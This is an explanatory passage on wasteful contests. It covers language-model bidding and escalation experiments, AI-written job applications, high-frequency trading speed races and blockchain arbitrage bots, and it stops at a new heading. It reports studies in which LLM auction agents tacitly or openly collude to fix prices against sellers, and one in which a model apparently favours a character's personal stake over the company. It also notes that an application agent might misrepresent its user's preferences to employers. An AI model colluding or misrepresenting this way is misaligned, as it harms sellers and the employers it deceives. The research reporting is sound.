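Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini for escalation of commitment. The model played a finance executive who gave $10 million to one of a company's two divisions, learned how that division did over the next five years, and then divided another $20 million between the two. People tend to favour their first choice most when it has gone badly and they were responsible for it. The model did the reverse, giving its first choice an average of $14.41 million after good results and $4.65 million after bad ones. When a predecessor had made the first choice and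 it had gone badly, the model gave that division slightly more, $5.18 million.

The model behaved differently when two copies discussed the decision. They favoured the failing division in 46.2 percent of cases when one copy had the final say and in 99.2 percent when they decided as equals. These results need checking because some of the paper's figures contradict each other. The paper reports that one division received an average of 46.2 percent of the money in the first group and 99.2 percent in the second, but 48.7 percent overall. The groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 73 percent.

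The model also escalated when the prompt gave it a personal stake. It played an executive who had championed a declining division for more than two decades, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce with a child's tuition to pay. On average it put 69 percent of a $50 million budget into that division. An executive with those options could profit from supporting the division, so the model may have served the character's interests at the company's expense rather than made the error people usually make.

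None of these experiments included a rival. Taken at face value, they imply that a single o4-mini agent would readily give up a losing contest, but that group discussion or a prompt that ties its identity to winning could make it less willing to quit.

### How language models bid

Auctions come closer to contests, because agents choose how much to offer for a prize. In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 models bid against each other in groups of three. Each bidder was given its own random value for the prize, between $0 and $99, and told to maximise its long-run profit. It wrote a plan, placed a bid, saw the results and reconsidered the plan before the next round. Each experiment lasted 15 rounds.

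In most auctions the losers pay nothing, so the models' mistakes mainly shifted money between the bidders and the seller. Such mistakes waste value only if they give the prize to a bidder who values it less than another bidder does. When the winner paid its own bid, the models bid more than the equilibrium bid of two-thirds of their value, as people do, and the excess went to the seller. When the winner paid only the second-highest bid, a bidder could do no better than to bid exactly its value. The models bid less than their value 66 percent of the time, whereas people in an earlier experiment bid more than theirs 67 percent of the time.

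Shah and colleagues also tested auctions in which the prize was worth the same to everyone but each bidder saw only an imprecise estimate of its value. The bidder with the most inflated estimate tends to win and pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. The GPT-4 models made this mistake, and as with people, the problem was worse with more bidders. Here too, the overpayment goes to the seller.

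The all-pay auction is different, because the losers' bids are gone. Shah and colleagues give the equilibrium bid for a bidder with value v as

(2/3) · v³/99².

A bidder who values the prize at 50 should bid 8.5, and one who values it at 90 should bid 49.6. The average bid is 16.5, so three rational bidders spend 49.5 in total on average. The highest of their three values averages 74.25, so they spend two-thirds of what the prize is worth to the winner. They keep the remaining third because none of them knows how highly the others value the prize.

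The GPT-4 models bid less than their own value in 213 of 225 cases, but a bid below value can still be far too high. In the all-pay auction, a bidder with a value of 50 that bids 40 is bidding nearly five times the equilibrium amount. The models did bid lower in the all-pay auction than in the other formats, as they should. However, their bids were not significantly lower than in the auction where only the winner pays its bid, although the average bid there should be twice as high. If the models had used the equilibrium bids for that auction in the all-pay auction, the three bidders would have spent a total of 99 on a prize worth 74 to the winner. The data are too noisy to tell how close they came to this.

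Some of the models' mistakes were easy to reduce. In the auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, they bid much closer to what theory predicts when the prompt led them to check whether a different bid would have earned more. More capable models may check this without such a prompt.

### Collusion among bidders

Better reasoning can also lower bids by making collusion easier. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), two bidders who each valued the prize at v competed in 300 auctions in which the winner paid its bid. Each earned an average of 0.006v per auction with one prompt and 0.115v with a differently worded prompt. These results date from March 2024, so they come from the GPT-4 generation of models or earlier.

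The seller lost what the bidders gained. If one of the bidders always bought the item, the seller's average revenue fell from about 0.99v to 0.77v, while the total surplus stayed at v. In a contest where the effort is useless, like the one between the consulting firms, the same restraint would save real resources and hurt nobody.

Collusion can also waste value by leading a seller to withdraw. Suppose an item is worth 100 to the bidders and costs 80 to make. The seller makes it at a price of 99 but not at 77, where the surplus of 20 disappears even though neither bidder has spent anything on competing. Less rivalry is therefore better only if the rivals' spending is lost or if the savings do not drive away the prize's supplier.

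Agents can collude without talking to each other. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* studied repeated auctions in which a platform posts a payout and the agents decide when to accept it. Several language models obtained higher payouts than they would have by competing when there were few bidders, but went back to competing when there were more.

A simple model explains why numbers matter. Suppose collusion brings a total gain of G in each auction and n agents take turns to collect it. An agent that breaks the arrangement gets G once and nothing afterwards. If δ is the weight an agent gives to the next auction relative to the current one, keeping to the arrangement pays when

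(G/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ G, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two agents can collude if δ is at least 0.5, but ten agents need a δ of at least 0.9. If the same applies in contests, agents will find restraint hardest in large groups, where the lottery contest wastes the most.

When agents can exchange messages, how much they collude varies widely between models. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* used OpenAI's o3 to score records of simulated auctions, out of 10, for evidence of illegal conduct. Grok 4 scored at least 7 in 75 percent of games, o3 itself in 51 percent, Claude Opus 4 in 36 percent and GPT-4o in 23 percent. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, scored at least 7 in 71 percent of games, and its V3 model, which has no separate reasoning stage, did so in 26 percent. This suggests that reasoning makes collusion more likely, but an AI judge's score is an uncertain measure of conduct and does not show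 how much the seller lost.

### Tests closer to a contest

No published experiment seems to compare how much stronger and weaker language models spend in a lottery contest or an all-pay auction. Results from negotiations and ordinary auctions are therefore only indirect evidence on whether more capable models would waste more in contests.

The closest study is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 38 games, one of them an all-pay auction. Competitiveness scores ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38 and did not vary systematically by developer. Affonso infers that agents from different developers will be interchangeable in competitive settings.

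That claim is too strong for contests. The competition category combines four games, and in two of them the losers pay nothing. A third is Colonel Blotto, in which players divide a fixed budget among several battlefields and so cannot overspend. The nine strongest models played only against fixed strategies, once in each condition. The other 16 models, which were mostly cheaper, played against each other. Scores could also fall within a narrow range if every model overspent by a similar amount.

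The models differed far more in cooperation. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its capability did. This could matter in repeated contests, where both agents gain if both limit their spending. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its partner cooperated, so two such agents might learn to keep their spending low, though two copies of GPT-5 Nano probably would not.

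The game Colonel Blotto can test how well language models allocate a budget. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a Colonel Blotto tournament in which people outperformed language models, so models that bargain well may not play other strategic games well.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* offers a prediction for the missing experiment. It argues that language models reproduce the solutions of well-known games from their training data, while people have to work them out and make errors. In a lottery contest, models would then waste less than people, who usually overbid, but no less than perfectly rational agents. The GPT-4 models that bid below their value in the second-price auction do not fit this prediction, because any auction textbook gives the right answer. The newer models that Affonso tested fit it better, since they bid close to their value in that auction.

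Testing the prediction would not cost much. Shah and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions for less than $400.

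## Job applications, grants and other costly signals

A job vacancy with several applicants is a contest, because all of them do the work of applying and only one gets the job. But the work may not be wasted, because an employer can use the applications to choose a better person. In this section, capability means the ability to produce a convincing application with little effort, which AI writing tools now give to almost anyone.

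Suppose four people apply for a job worth 100 to whoever gets it. Two are strong candidates and two are weak, and the employer can't tell which are which. Writing a cover letter that addresses the details of the job takes time and effort worth 20 for a strong candidate and 40 for a weak one, who first has to look up what the strong candidates already know.

If only the strong candidates write such a letter, the employer picks one of them at random, and each has a one-in-two chance, worth 50. A weak candidate who also wrote one would have a one-in-three chance, worth 33, which is less than the 40 it would cost. Weak candidates therefore don't write one, and the employer can treat the letter as a sign of ability even if nothing in it proves ability. This works only because better candidates can write the letter with less effort. The economist Michael Spence described this mechanism, known as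 costly signalling, in 1973.

The two letters cost 40 in total and raise the chance of hiring a strong candidate from one half to certainty. If a strong candidate is worth 60 more to the employer than a weak one, the letters add 30 on average, so 10 is wasted. If the difference is 100, they add 50, which is 10 more than they cost.

A tool that halves everyone's costs lowers the cost of a weak candidate's letter to 20, which is worth it for a one-in-three chance of the job. If the strong candidates respond by putting twice as much work into their letters, the costs return to 20 for them and 40 for weak candidates, and the only difference is in the letters themselves. But if the tool writes the best possible letter at a cost of 1, all four candidates send one. The total cost is then only 4, but the employer is back to choosing at random.

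### The share of the reward that signalling wastes

*How Wasteful is Signaling?*, by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, calculates the loss in a market with candidates of every quality θ. A candidate whom employers recognise as having quality θ gets a reward of sθ^β, where s measures the stakes. An application that takes D units of work reduces the net reward of a candidate of quality θ by D · θ^(−σ).

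The exponent β measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived quality. A candidate who seems twice as good gets twice the reward if β = 1 and four times the reward if β = 2. The exponent σ measures how much less effort the work takes for better candidates. A candidate who is twice as good needs half the effort for the same application if σ = 1 and about 71 percent of the effort if σ = 0.5.

Any candidate could pass for someone slightly better by doing slightly more work. In an equilibrium where employers can tell everyone apart, this must not pay. The work D(θ) that employers expect from each quality therefore has to rise just fast enough for the extra cost to equal the extra reward:

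D′(θ) · θ^(−σ) = sβθ^(β−1).

The very lowest quality does no work, so adding up these increases from zero gives

D(θ) = s · β/(β + σ) · θ^(β+σ).

Multiplying by θ^(−σ) turns the work into a cost of β/(β + σ) · sθ^β. The reward is sθ^β, so the share of the reward that each candidate spends on signalling is

β/(β + σ).

With β = σ = 1 and s = 1, a candidate of quality 40 does 800 units of work at a cost of 1/40 each, for a total of 20, or half the reward of 40. For a candidate of quality 80, the work costs 40 out of a reward of 80. If σ falls to 0.5, the share rises to two thirds, and the two costs become about 27 and 53. Strong candidates have to do enough work to deter those just below them from matching it, which uses up more of the reward when those rivals can do the same work at nearly the same cost.

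The formula compares the cost with what candidates would get if employers could see their quality for free. It leaves out anything the employer gains from the information.

### What a writing tool changes

The formula doesn't include the stakes or the difficulty of the work, so a tool that makes applications easier for everyone in the same proportion doesn't change the wasted share, because candidates make up for it by doing more. The shape of the cost curve doesn't matter here either, whereas in the lottery contest, easier effort left spending unchanged only if the tool didn't change that shape.

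This result assumes that candidates can always put more work into an application. But a cover letter can only be so well tailored, and many forms have a word limit. Once a tool helps most candidates reach those limits, their applications look alike, and strong candidates can't do more to stand out.

A tool that helps weak candidates more than strong ones lowers σ, which raises the wasted share. With β = 1, the share is 80 percent at σ = 0.25 and 91 percent at σ = 0.1. At σ = 0 the work takes everyone the same effort, so it can't separate strong candidates from weak ones. Candidates then have no reason to do it, and the waste disappears, but selection is poor.

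A tool could also have the opposite effect. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows in a model that giving applicants generative AI can either increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes. Mistakes can fall, for example, if able people use the tool better than others do, which would raise σ.

AI can also make applications more informative by removing an irrelevant advantage. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* points out that well-funded scientists could always pay for help with their English, and that AI now gives everyone such help. If fluent English has little to do with the job, an employer learns more from cover letters when every applicant's English is good.

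Employers also judge people by samples of their work, such as a coding test. *Performance Manipulation* models candidates who can use both creative and mechanistic effort. Able candidates gain more than others only from creative effort, so a test reveals ability as long as candidates put in some of it. As AI improves, candidates in the model switch to mechanistic effort, and beyond some level of AI capability they all perform alike. Competition adds to the problem because it leads low-ability candidates, but not high-ability ones, to put in more mechanistic effort than they would without rivals.

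The paper's evidence is nearly 1,500 programs from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Stronger contestants used 50 to 100 percent more creative techniques than weaker ones, depending on the estimate, but about the same number of mechanistic ones. Because these competitions took place before ChatGPT, they support the claim that tests work when AI is weak but can't show whether tests fail when it is strong.

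*Performance Manipulation* recommends giving more to the top performers because this draws out creative work, whereas in Frankel and Kartik's model steeper rewards lead to more waste. The theories differ because they place different values on the effort. A cover letter has no use after the hiring decision, so Frankel and Kartik's model fits it better, but a competition entry may be software that somebody needs.

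### More candidates and fewer prizes

When candidates compete for a fixed number of jobs, the number of rivals determines how steeply rewards rise with quality. Suppose there is one job and N candidates, and every quality between 0 and 1 is equally common. A candidate of quality θ is better than all N − 1 rivals with probability θ^(N−1), so β = N − 1. If σ = 1, the wasted share is

(N − 1)/N,

the same as in the lottery contest. Ten candidates waste 90 percent of the job's value, or 95 percent if σ falls to 0.5.

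Frankel and Kartik prove that more candidates always raise the wasted share and more prizes always lower it. With three candidates and σ = 1, their equations give a loss of 67 percent of the value of one job, or 42 percent of the combined value of two such jobs. As the number of candidates grows, together they spend almost the full value of the prizes, even if costs rise steeply. In a lottery contest, steeply rising costs do keep part of the prize from being wasted.

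An equal gain in productivity for everyone can also hurt candidates directly. In *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, Wang (2025) models research assistants who compete for a fixed number of places on doctoral programmes. If AI makes all of them more productive, more of them have a strong record to show, and each strong record is worth less. With 10 places, a candidate with a strong record would have a one-in-two chance if 20 candidates had one, but a one-in-five chance if 50 did. Wang finds that the research assistants can end up worse off even though they produce more.

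### When no signal would be better

To examine whether candidates and employers would do better without wasteful signalling, Frankel and Kartik compare it with a market in which nobody signals and employers treat every candidate as average. In their model, firms compete to hire workers and then decide how much to invest in each one. The investment pays off more with better workers, so information about quality raises total output.

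With β = 2, signalling is worth the effort only if the standard deviation of quality is more than √(2/σ) times the average. If the average quality is 50 and σ = 2, the standard deviation must exceed 50. If a tool lowers σ to 0.5, the standard deviation must exceed 100, which requires a few candidates to be far better than the rest. So when candidates are fairly similar, losing the signal is a gain, because employers lose little information and candidates save the effort.

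In the model, every worker finds a job, so the information only affects how much firms invest. An employer with one vacancy also uses it to decide whom to hire. In the example with four applicants, the letters were worth writing if a strong candidate was worth at least 80 more than a weak one.

### AI-written applications in a freelance market

The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. They used a language model to score how well each proposal addressed the details of the job, and measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application.

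Before ChatGPT, the proposals behaved like costly signals. Proposals that took longer to write scored higher, even among those by the same worker, and workers who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. Employers valued the signal too. A score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by about $26, when the average bid was $149.

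| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Applications the employer probably considered | about 12 | about 17 |
| Average time per application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Value of a score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
| Average winning bid | $113 | $108 |

These patterns changed in the last two years. The figures for time and the value of the score come from the final four months of the data. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer to write now tended to score lower, and scores no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Galdin and Silbert conclude that employers stopped demanding the signal, but the estimate of $15 suggests that employers still gave it some weight.

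Because ability is hard to observe, Galdin and Silbert used a model to estimate how losing the signal affects hiring. They fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market with proposals that take no effort to write and carry no information. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

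Prices explain part of this shift. More able workers tend to have higher costs, so they lose out when employers choose more by price. Their past record on the website doesn't help them much, since the characteristics that employers can see explain only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. Workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost lose the most, with employers hiring them 24 percent less often.

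However, total surplus falls by only 1 percent. Workers' surplus falls by 4 percent, while employers' surplus rises by less than 1 percent. Employers get weaker workers but pay them about 5 percent less. Workers save the effort of writing, and those who now get the jobs can often do them more cheaply.

That 1 percent probably understates the harm from AI-written applications, because the simulation holds the number of applications fixed, while in the actual market it more than doubled. Multiplying the averages in the table gives a total of about 43 minutes of applicants' time for each job before ChatGPT and 68 minutes afterwards, even though each application took less time. Employers probably never considered about 17 of the 29 applications for each job before ChatGPT, and 46 of the 63 afterwards.

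With 29 candidates, the simplest version of Frankel and Kartik's tournament predicts that 97 percent of the job's value is lost. But the 43 minutes at $20 an hour comes to only $14, for a job that paid $113. Unless freelancers earn very little beyond the cost of doing the work, the actual waste was much lower than this. One reason is that freelancers also compete on price, and a lower price transfers money to the employer instead of wasting it.

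Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when the same website introduced its AI tool in April 2023. Only workers with the more expensive memberships could use it, so the researchers could compare workers with and without access. Using the tool made proposals 1.3 standard deviations more tailored, and workers who had written the least tailored proposals gained the most. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, the tool lowered σ.

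Tailored proposals became a weaker signal, but workers did not escalate their effort. The correlation between a tailored proposal and a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent, and workers sent most of the AI's drafts with little or no editing. Employers paid more attention to workers' past record instead, which makes it harder for newcomers to get started. Newcomers may then have to take badly paid jobs to build up a record, and they could lose more that way than they did by writing proposals.

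Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall number of hires or in wages. This is consistent with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which the totals also change little and the main effect is on who gets hired. But the shift towards weaker workers is still an estimate from a model, and nobody has observed it directly.

Some evidence suggests that skill in using the tool could become a new signal. Better writers spent more time editing the AI's drafts, and the same worker was more likely to get an offer after editing for longer. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports a similar result from two field experiments on cover letters. AI improved weaker applicants' letters most but didn't get them more interviews, because it mainly improved the standard passages that recruiters care less about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters that people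 had written themselves.

### Growing numbers of applications

Other institutions have also seen large increases. Applications for the European Union's postdoctoral fellowships rose from 10,360 in 2024 to 17,066 in 2025 (European Commission, *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals*, 2025) and 21,627 in 2026 (European Commission, *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications*, 2026). MSCA-GLOPOL's *European Commission Announces Submission Figures for MSCA Doctoral Networks 2026 Call* (2026) gives figures for a related scheme that funds doctoral training, and NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives figures for its machine-learning conference.

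| | Earlier | Latest | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU postdoctoral fellowships | 10,360 (2024) | 21,627 (2026) | 109% |
| EU doctoral networks | 1,616 (2025) | 1,939 (2026) | 20% |
| NeurIPS papers | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 128% |

The number of fellowships has not kept up with the number of applications. The European Commission's *MSCA awards €404.3 million to postdoctoral researchers* (2026) reports 1,610 awards for the 2025 fellowships, a success rate of 9.6 percent. The 2026 budget will pay for about 1,600, so with more applications the rate should fall to about 7.4 percent.

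If a fellowship proposal takes €5,000 worth of a researcher's time, all the proposals together cost about €52 million in 2024 and €108 million in 2026. The 2026 figure is more than a quarter of the €399 million the scheme will pay out. If an AI tool halved the work per proposal, the 2026 total would fall to about €54 million, close to the 2024 level, so the growth in the number of proposals would have used up the whole saving.

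Factors other than AI also contributed to this growth, and may have contributed more. Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* links the jump in 2025 to the EU's efforts to recruit researchers from abroad and to cuts in American science funding. NeurIPS has grown along with its field, and part of that growth came before ChatGPT.

The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, says in a Federal Register notice (2025) that AI tools have enabled lead researchers to submit more than 40 distinct applications. The same notice announces a limit on applications per person. These cases show what the tools make possible, but they are not typical, since few researchers submit more than six applications a year.

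### Congestion and easier search

Each additional application also makes more work for the people who read it. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues discuss AI agents that apply for jobs on people's behalf. Each applicant has good reason to use one, but together they may flood employers with applications, making screening more expensive and the right candidate harder to find.

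Suppose a job is worth 100 and all applications look alike, so every applicant has the same chance of getting it. People keep applying until that chance is worth no more than the cost of applying. If an application costs 5, there will be 20 applicants, and if it costs 1, there will be 100. Applicants spend 100 in total either way, so cheaper applications save them nothing as a group. But if each application costs the employer 0.5 to read, the employer's total reading cost rises from 10 to 50.

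Employers can avoid that cost by reading only some applications. On Freelancer.com, they receive around 60 within a few minutes, Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. But the more applications employers skip, the more likely they are to miss the best candidate.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to make search easier. An agent can compare thousands of vacancies and work out from a conversation what its user wants, so people may find jobs that suit them better. In the example, better matches would have to add more than 40 to the value of each job to make up for the extra reading. If the employer also used AI and cut the cost of reading an application to 0.05, reading 100 applications would cost only 5, and better matches would not have to add anything. But faster reading doesn't help the employer choose if the applications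 don't distinguish the candidates.

Better search doesn't automatically lead to better matches. Cui and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and Horton in which employers got AI help writing job posts. The employers posted more jobs, but the number of matches did not increase.

Galdin and Silbert suggest that making applications easier to write helps when applicants want to inform employers, for example about which kinds of work they prefer, and does harm when they only want to persuade. An applicant gains by describing those preferences honestly when jobs are easy to find, and an agent can do this in every application with almost no effort. But if 60 people want the same job, an agent whose only goal is an offer will present every vacancy as its user's first choice.

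## Speed races among trading algorithms

Trading firms' computers have competed against each other for about two decades. In this section, capability mostly means how quickly a firm's computers react to news, but for the investors discussed at the end, it means how accurately their AI predicts prices.

### How latency arbitrage works

Suppose a fund tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In New York, a market maker (a firm that makes money by always offering to buy and sell) offers 1,000 shares of the fund at $100.01 each. Then the price of futures on the same index jumps in Chicago, which makes the fund worth $100.10. For a moment the New York offer is out of date, and every fast trading firm knows it. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while its rivals send orders to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If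 an order to buy arrives first, its sender gains $90 at the market maker's expense and everyone else's message fails. Economists call this latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a computer responds.

The market maker usually loses the race even when it is as fast as every other firm. If ten firms have the same equipment and one of them made the offer, the other nine all try to take it. The market maker then loses the race nine times in ten, for an average loss of $81 per jump, and has to charge investors more to make up for it. If it makes 20 ordinary trades of 1,000 shares between jumps, it needs about $4 extra on each.

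The $90 is therefore a transfer, and much of it ultimately comes from investors. The waste is what the firms spend trying to trade before their rivals.

### A prize that did not shrink

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied arbitrage between index futures in Chicago and the largest fund that tracks the index. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per futures contract, and the number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility. They estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

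In most markets, competition reduces the profit on each sale because rivals undercut each other, but competing on speed does not reduce the profit available from a gap between two prices. A faster trader closes the gap sooner, but the gap still opens whenever the index jumps, and its width depends on the size of the jump. As in a contest with a fixed prize, the total the firms can win stays the same even if every firm becomes ten times as fast.

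Cheaper equipment need not save them anything either, because free entry lets more firms enter when costs fall. Ten equally fast firms can share the $75 million and break even if the equipment costs each of them $7.5 million a year, and 15 can if it costs $5 million.

The constant profits show that the prize stayed the same size, but not how much the firms spent to win it. Some investments were large. *Do high frequency traders need to be regulated* mentions a fibre-optic cable from Chicago that Spread Networks built for $300 million. Budish and colleagues report that it cut the round-trip time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and that microwave links overtook it within a few years. The cable cost as much as four years of profits from the futures trade, although traders could also use it for many other trades.

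### Counting the races

These races are hard to see in ordinary exchange records, which leave out failed orders. The records show that one firm bought at a stale price, but not that three other firms tried to.

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses a record of every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel orders. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain the messages. The data cover the companies in the FTSE 350 index on 43 trading days in 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages, with times accurate to a microsecond (a millionth of a second).

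Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two traders acted on the same stock at the same price, at least one of them was trying to trade, and some succeeded while others failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second trader could not have been responding to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message, and the fastest traders needed another 29 to react. The time limit between messages therefore averaged about 200 microseconds, and they capped it at 500.

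The average company in the FTSE 100, which contains the largest of these companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. Together, these races lasted 0.043 seconds but accounted for 22 percent of the company's trading volume. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after a losing one but overtook it by chance inside the exchange's systems. This small element of luck makes the races slightly less decisive than an all-pay auction.

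Six firms won 82 percent of the races and also lost 87 percent of them (a race can have several losers), so they were mostly racing each other. In the contest models, equal rivals like these waste the most. The six also gained at the expense of slower firms. They accounted for about 80 percent of the taking in races but had made only 42 percent of the offers taken.

The average race was worth just under £2, and about a fifth of races lost money when measured against the market price one second later. But with about 71,000 races a day, profits on this one exchange totaled £132,000 a day. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about £60 million a year was at stake across the British stock market and about $5 billion a year worldwide.

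These estimates depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. The worldwide figures in the table are for 2018.

| Time allowed between messages | Races per day (average FTSE 100 company) | Share of all trading volume | Fall in trading costs without races | At stake worldwide per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 7% | $2.3 billion |
| Main method, about 200 microseconds | 537 | 21% | 17% | $4.8 billion |
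| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 42% | $8.4 billion |

Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated the worldwide figures from nine weeks on one exchange. They multiplied the rate of profit in London by trading volumes elsewhere, without adjusting for differences between markets. In the United States, 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues trade the same stocks, which probably creates more stale prices than in London. The estimate also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies. The true total could well be higher than $5 billion, but confirming this would require similar data from other markets.

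### From the sum at stake to the resources used up

The $5 billion is the size of the prize, and Aquilina and colleagues did not measure what firms spent to win it. Contest theory gives only a rough idea of that spending. Six equal firms in a lottery contest would together spend five-sixths of the prize, or about $4.2 billion. Free entry could raise spending to the full $5 billion. If the leading firms have advantages that newcomers can't buy, they may spend much less and keep the rest as profit. Aquilina and colleagues seem to think firms do keep some of the prize as profit, since they describe the races as earning billions for a few trading firms and "other parties in the speed race".

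Only part of the spending on speed is waste. Firms pay exchanges for faster data and for space next to the exchanges' computers, and whatever they pay above the exchanges' own costs is a transfer. The microwave towers, specialised chips, undersea cables and engineers' time are real costs. Aquilina and colleagues consider the engineers' time perhaps the most important investment. If firms spent $4 billion and $1 billion of that was profit for exchanges, the waste would be $3 billion.

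### Whether investors get better prices in return

That calculation assumes that speed benefits no one else, which defenders of fast trading dispute. They believe fast trading makes markets more efficient, meaning prices reflect news sooner, and more liquid, meaning investors can trade easily at a good price (Romero 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*). *Do high frequency traders need to be regulated* cites three studies in which fast traders increased liquidity and reduced short-term volatility.

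Aquilina and colleagues agree that investors gained when computers replaced people on trading floors. However, most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms still measured their speed in milliseconds around 2010, and the race to save microseconds came later. There is therefore good evidence that automation in general helped investors, but only weak evidence that the most recent gains in speed did.

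Studies of fast trading as a whole also combine two activities with opposite effects. Firms that quote prices make trading cheaper for investors, while firms that pick off stale quotes make it more expensive, and the same firm often does both. Aquilina and colleagues separated the two and found that firms that had quoted prices lost money on trades in races and made a modest profit on other trades, even when they were among the fastest. Their main estimate is that eliminating the races would lower the cost of trading £1 million of shares from a little over £300 to about £260. So even if investors are much better off than they were in 1995, they can still be paying more than they need to.

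The saving might not show up as a lower price. Exchanges set a minimum step between prices, and where the gap between buying and selling prices is already one step wide, market makers would offer more shares instead. The 17 percent figure also assumes that competition would make market makers pass on the whole saving.

It is harder to argue that the race is useful because it makes prices more accurate. Accurate share prices can help companies and investors decide where to put their money, but nobody makes that decision differently because a price was right ten microseconds sooner. The information in these races is also public, so if the winner had not traded on it, the loser would have corrected the price a moment later.

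### Arbitrage on blockchains

Automated traders on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain, use up a different resource, the network's limited computing capacity. Exchanges there are programs that set prices by formula. If one exchange sells a token for 100 and another buys it for 103, a bot can trade with both in a single transaction and keep the 3, minus a fee. Each transaction uses some of the network's capacity, measured in units called gas, and the bot pays for the gas even if it finds nothing to trade.

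Bots compete partly by bidding to have their transactions processed first. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025) explains that some networks process transactions in order of arrival, which rewards speed, while others put those with the highest fee first. (MEV is the profit that traders can make from the order of transactions, and Layer 2s are cheaper networks that run on top of the Ethereum blockchain.) *It's time to talk about L2 MEV* reports that users of one trading bot on Base, a Layer 2 network, paid 43 times as much in gas fees as other users did. Most of this money is transferred to whoever runs the network, so high bids by themselves waste little.

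Bots can also compete by sending more transactions, which uses up capacity. If an opportunity is worth $5, the bots can together make 500 attempts at one cent each before they lose money, or 5,000 at a tenth of a cent. As with the consulting firms' proposals, making each attempt cheaper leaves total spending the same but increases the burden on outsiders.

Fees on the newer networks are low enough for bots to send a stream of transactions that check prices and trade only if they find a gap. Solmaz and colleagues found that in the first quarter of 2025, bots looking for this kind of arbitrage used about 7 percent of all gas on Arbitrum, 51 percent on Base and 55 percent on Optimism. On Optimism, transactions that checked prices without trading used 52 percent of all gas, nearly all of the bots' share. Counting failed transactions would miss much of this activity, because a program that finds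 no opportunity can end without registering a failure.

Adding capacity to a network may not help users other than bots much. According to Flashbots' *MEV and the limits of scaling* (2025), Base increased its capacity by 11 million units of gas per second between November 2024 and February 2025, about three times Ethereum's entire capacity. Bots used almost all of the increase, which kept fees higher for everyone else. Two operators sent more than 80 percent of these transactions, so even a contest between two main rivals can fill a network.

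Flashbots makes this argument to support a new kind of auction it designed, and its figures cover only four months. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* estimates that speculative transactions used about a quarter of the gas on both Base and Arbitrum throughout 2025. That is half the share Solmaz and colleagues found on Base for the first quarter but more than three times the share they found on Arbitrum, so the two studies probably count different things.

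The share of gas also isn't the same as the share of value lost. When the transactions fill capacity that would otherwise have stayed idle, processing them uses up only electricity and hardware. The losses are greater when higher fees drive away people who had a use for the network. None of these studies estimates the total for either kind of loss.

Better software could reduce this waste. Wu and Öz, in *To Wait or To Probe*, distinguish bots that find an opportunity before sending a transaction from bots that send transactions to find one. Failed attempts by the two kinds look the same on the blockchain, so Wu and Öz had to examine how each transaction ran to tell them apart. Bots that find the opportunity first need fewer attempts, although they still waste one when a rival gets there before them. But as long as an attempt costs almost nothing, operators have little reason to pay for software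 that makes fewer of them.

### When investors adopt the same AI

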